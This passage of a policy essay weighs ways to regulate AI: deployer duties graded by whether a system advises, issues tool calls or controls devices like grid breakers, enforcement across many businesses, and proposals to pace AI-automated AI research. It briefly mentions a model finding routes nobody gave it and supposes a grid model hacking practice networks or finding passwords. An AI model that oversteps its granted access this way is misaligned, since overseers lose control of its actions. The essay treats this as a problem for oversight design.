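The second premise is hard to deny, since an AI system can affect the outside world only through some channel. But some harms build up from many small effects. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, gives the example of smartphones, which some people blame for worse mental health among teenagers. If they are right, no single phone or app caused the harm, and an official who approved each product separately would have missed it. AI companions might have a similar effect. Leicht prefers rules on developers and on inputs such as compute and data, and accepts that some preventable harms would follow, including scams. But rules on training compute would probably miss the harms from companions too,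 because a companion app can run on a small model. A threshold on the number of users, like the one in the EU's criteria for systemic risk, would suit these harms better.

Leicht also argues that autonomy breaks the link between a person and what a system does, because an agent may have vague instructions or work for many people at once. This is a strong objection to rules that hold someone responsible for every outcome. It is a weaker objection to a rule about what an agent is connected to, because a company that gives an agent access to a bank account knows it has done so, even if it can predict little about the agent's next payment.

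The best evidence for the third premise is the SEC's market access rule, which applied to orders from AI agents without amendment. The classes stay the same even if a change of setting moves the grid model from advice to direct control in seconds, and a law can require the operator to report the move. The control software could also send the regulator a record of each change. A regulator has no comparable record of when a given ability starts to need only a tenth of the compute it used to.

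People can also design a route that falls just outside a definition. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then planned a missile that would enter an orbital path but hit its target before completing a full circle, which the treaty did not forbid. The two countries agreed on better wording in 1979. A company could do something similar with AI by hiring someone to approve every command without reading it.

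Even a genuine approval step can become outdated. In 1842 a Massachusetts court held that a railway worker had accepted the dangers of the job, partly because it thought workers were best placed to prevent accidents. Air brakes and automatic couplers later made it possible to prevent many deaths, but only the railway companies could install them. Most didn't, so in 1893 Congress required the equipment and barred employers without it from arguing that the worker had accepted the risk. Similarly, an engineer who approves a model's commands may be the best safeguard today, but if the model later sends 50 commands a minute, the company that set that pace will be better placed to prevent a mistake.

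The fourth premise is weakest for models that find routes nobody gave them, as OpenAI's did. Physical separation helps, but a system needs more of it the better its model is at hacking, so a pathway rule cannot work alone for the most capable models.

### Many deployers, few developers

A regulator can know all the leading AI developers, but any company with an internet connection can deploy AI. Suppose 300,000 businesses in a country use agents that can send money or messages, and the regulator has 150 inspectors who can each check 20 businesses a year. The inspectors would check each business about once every 100 years.

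Kaplow's work suggests a partial answer. He gives the example of dry cleaners, which use chemicals that can poison water. Each shop is too small to study the danger, so the government should study it once and publish a list of permitted disposal methods. Small businesses that use AI agents are in a similar position. A bakery can't assess the risk that its agent will be tricked by a forged invoice, but it could easily follow a rule that payments over €1,000 to a new payee need the owner's approval.

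Detailed rules also need to be learned only by the people they cover. Kaplow describes complicated rules on the routes that lorries carrying dangerous goods may take. Most drivers never need to read them, while companies that regularly carry such goods have good reason to learn them. Similarly, most deployers could ignore a rule on AI that controls heavy machinery.

If the strictest duties applied only to direct actuation where one fault could affect more than 1,000 people, perhaps 2,000 operators would have to file, and the same 150 inspectors could visit each one every year. Many would be electricity, water and transport companies that regulators already inspect. For payments, the law could require banks to run the checks, as the SEC required of brokers.

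That leaves many agents that do other things, such as send emails, without an inspector or bank to check them. Regulators would mostly learn about them from complaints. It would be easier to require developers to build in logs and spending limits, but open-weight models can be run without them. There is little evidence yet on how well governments can enforce AI duties across many deployers. The EU will provide some after December 2027, when its rules for high-risk uses begin to apply.

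### AI that builds the next AI

AI companies increasingly use their own models to write code, run experiments and train later models. In some cases the only effects outside the company may be higher electricity use and, months later, a much more capable model. The Carnegie report on SB 53 says California will need to respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and progress becomes extremely fast.

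A pathway rule technically covers this work, because it consists of tool calls. But the grades that work for circuit breakers would wrongly rate each action as harmless, because an experiment affects nobody outside the company and an engineer can usually delete the result. The danger comes from the actions taken together, and by the time the new model has an outside effect, it may be too late to object to how the company built it.

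Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, propose rules aimed directly at this problem, after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development deliberately. They call their proposals tentative. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models. Others would continue to allow some progress:

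- Companies would use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, and would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research.
- Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
- Companies would have to stay under a limit on risk, which outside assessors would estimate.

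The first of these is a compute rule, but it depends on how a company uses its compute, so it would apply even to a company that trained all its models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It lets a company use at most 5% of its compute for research on making models more capable. The share would not become too small or too large as companies bought more chips, but better methods would still weaken the rule. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, 5% would achieve as much after a year as 15% did at the start. Lifland and colleagues would therefore have the government measure the models' abilities and adjust the shares.

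An auditor could apply the nine-month rule without a test score, by checking when a model finished training. A model that finished in March could not work on AI research until December. The auditor would also have to decide what counts as AI research, which is hard when the same model fixes bugs in a company's chatbot and in its training code.

Lifland and colleagues think the limit on risk would be best if governments could implement it well, because it would reward companies for using safer methods even when they were less efficient. But it requires subjective judgments, which an incompetent or malicious government could misuse. Their example is a limit of less than 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would impose a total risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²).

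### The record so far

The table compares the rules from earlier sections. A rule held if, after circumstances changed, it still covered the main cases lawmakers had in mind. It was repaired if a legislature, agency or court had to change or reinterpret it. It failed if it missed important cases or became unworkable, and no lasting fix followed.

| Rule | Scope depends on | What changed | Result |
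|---|---|---|---|
| US export limits on computers, from 1992 | Processing speed | Ordinary computers passed the limit, and buyers linked cheap ones together | Failed despite repeated increases |
| US limits for military buyers of computers, 1996–2000 | Who the buyer is | Little, but sellers often couldn't tell military buyers from civilian ones | Failed and ended in 2000 |
| US limits on AI chips, 2022 | Chip performance | Nvidia designed chips just under the limits | Repaired in 2023, then designed around again |
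| US export rules on advanced chips | Shipping the chip | Chinese companies rented chips abroad | Repaired in November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | Developers got more ability from less compute | Held so far |
| SB 53, definition of a frontier model | 10²⁶ operations | Some models that advanced the frontier needed less | Failed in part, with no amendment yet |
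| SB 53, reportable incidents | Mostly death or injury | Models broke into other companies' systems and injured nobody | Failed, with amendments proposed |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Declared purpose | General-purpose models had no single purpose, and neither do many agents | Repaired for models before adoption, unsettled for agents |
| GDPR Article 22 | Lack of human involvement | Lenders made the final decision but nearly always followed a low score | Repaired by a court in 2023 |
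| US exemption for clinical software, 2016 | Whether a clinician can check the advice | Neural networks made some advice harder to explain | Held so far, with new guidance in 2026 |
| US law on supervised driving | A person watching the road | Software did most of the driving, and some drivers stopped watching | Failed in part |
| California traffic tickets | A human driver | Some cars had no driver | Repaired in 2026 |
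| SEC market access rule, 2010 | An order's route to the exchange | AI agents began to place orders | Held |

Limits on technical performance needed the most repairs, as the literature on technology-neutral law would predict. But rules based on use or human involvement did not do much better. The computer export rules for military buyers failed because sellers lacked information, not because technology changed. The GDPR's rule and the law on supervised driving ran into trouble because a person was formally in charge but seldom changed the outcome. This also counts against a pathway rule, because it places its lightest duties on systems whose outputs a person must act on.

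All three rules that held can be adjusted without new legislation. The European Commission can designate models below 10²⁵ operations, the FDA can revise its guidance, and each broker sets its own trading limits. This supports Bennett Moses's view that institutions matter more than wording. But adjustability isn't sufficient, because the limit on computers failed even though officials kept adjusting it.

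The market access rule is the only clear pathway rule in the table with a long record, and it had the advantage that every order already had to pass through a licensed firm. The EU's compute threshold has applied only since August 2025. People also tend to write about rules that went wrong. Every work in Salvador's review calls some rule obsolete, so these works can show how rules decay but not how many lasted.

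### Combining the rules

Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide which safeguards they need. A legislature could add a third part, in which the causal pathway decides the duties of whoever puts the model to work:

1. A developer must test for a few dangerous abilities if it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research or trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. It must do so before using the model internally as well as before release.
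2. The results determine how strictly the developer and its customers must control the model.
3. A deployer has duties that depend on whether the system gives advice, makes tool calls or controls a device, and on how many people one fault could affect.

Suppose the electricity operator wants to use its model, which took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The developer has to test the model and finds that it can break into 30 of 40 practice networks. The operator therefore can't rely on a password to keep the model away from equipment it isn't supposed to control, because the model might find the password. If the model had broken into only three networks, ordinary access controls might be enough. The operator's other duties depend on how it installs the model.

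| Installation | What the operator must do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on a screen | Run the model on a network with no link to the breakers, and use practice drills to check whether engineers notice bad advice | A separate network and staff time for drills |
| Commands after approval | Give engineers enough time and information to refuse, and log each decision | Slower repairs in a storm |
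| Direct control | Get an inspection first, limit how many breakers the model can reach, and add a separate controller that blocks power to any line where a crew has signed in | New equipment, and less help from the model in a large storm |

If the model proposes 240 commands during a storm and an engineer needs 30 seconds to check each one, approval takes two hours of the engineer's time, and some homes go without power for longer. Direct control avoids this delay, but a limit of four breakers would confine the model to one substation when a storm might damage lines at twenty. The operator could ask for a higher limit if it showed that the separate controller worked.

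The three parts would go out of date in different ways, so one can sometimes still apply when another no longer does. If better training methods let a team of 30 build the grid model with 10²⁴ operations, the developer would not have to test it, but the operator would still need an inspection before giving the model direct control. The operator wouldn't know whether the model was good at hacking, so the law could require deployers to treat an untested model as if it had scored high on the hacking test. Small developers would then have a reason to test voluntarily, since their customers would otherwise face stricter controls.

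They would probably also be the first to object, because testing costs money and many developers of open-weight models have little. David Sacks's complaint about a threshold of 10²⁵ would also apply to the "or" in the developer's duty, but changing "or" to "and" would exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer to drop compute and keep the spending test.

Leicht would object to the third part, because he criticises the EU AI Act for subjecting the same system to general, risk-based and industry rules at once, and this design would too. The electricity operator could make the same complaint, because it must already follow safety rules for automatic controllers. A legislature could reduce the overlap by letting each industry's regulator, such as the electricity regulator, enforce the deployment duties as part of its existing inspections, but then every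 one of these regulators would need people who understand AI.

Lifland and colleagues would probably find the design too weak on AI used inside laboratories. It requires a test before internal use, but a company whose model passed could then use it continuously to develop its successor, and each step would count only as a minor tool call under the deployment duties. A legislature that wanted to prevent this would need to add a fourth part, such as the nine-month rule, which the leading AI companies would have the strongest commercial reasons to resist.
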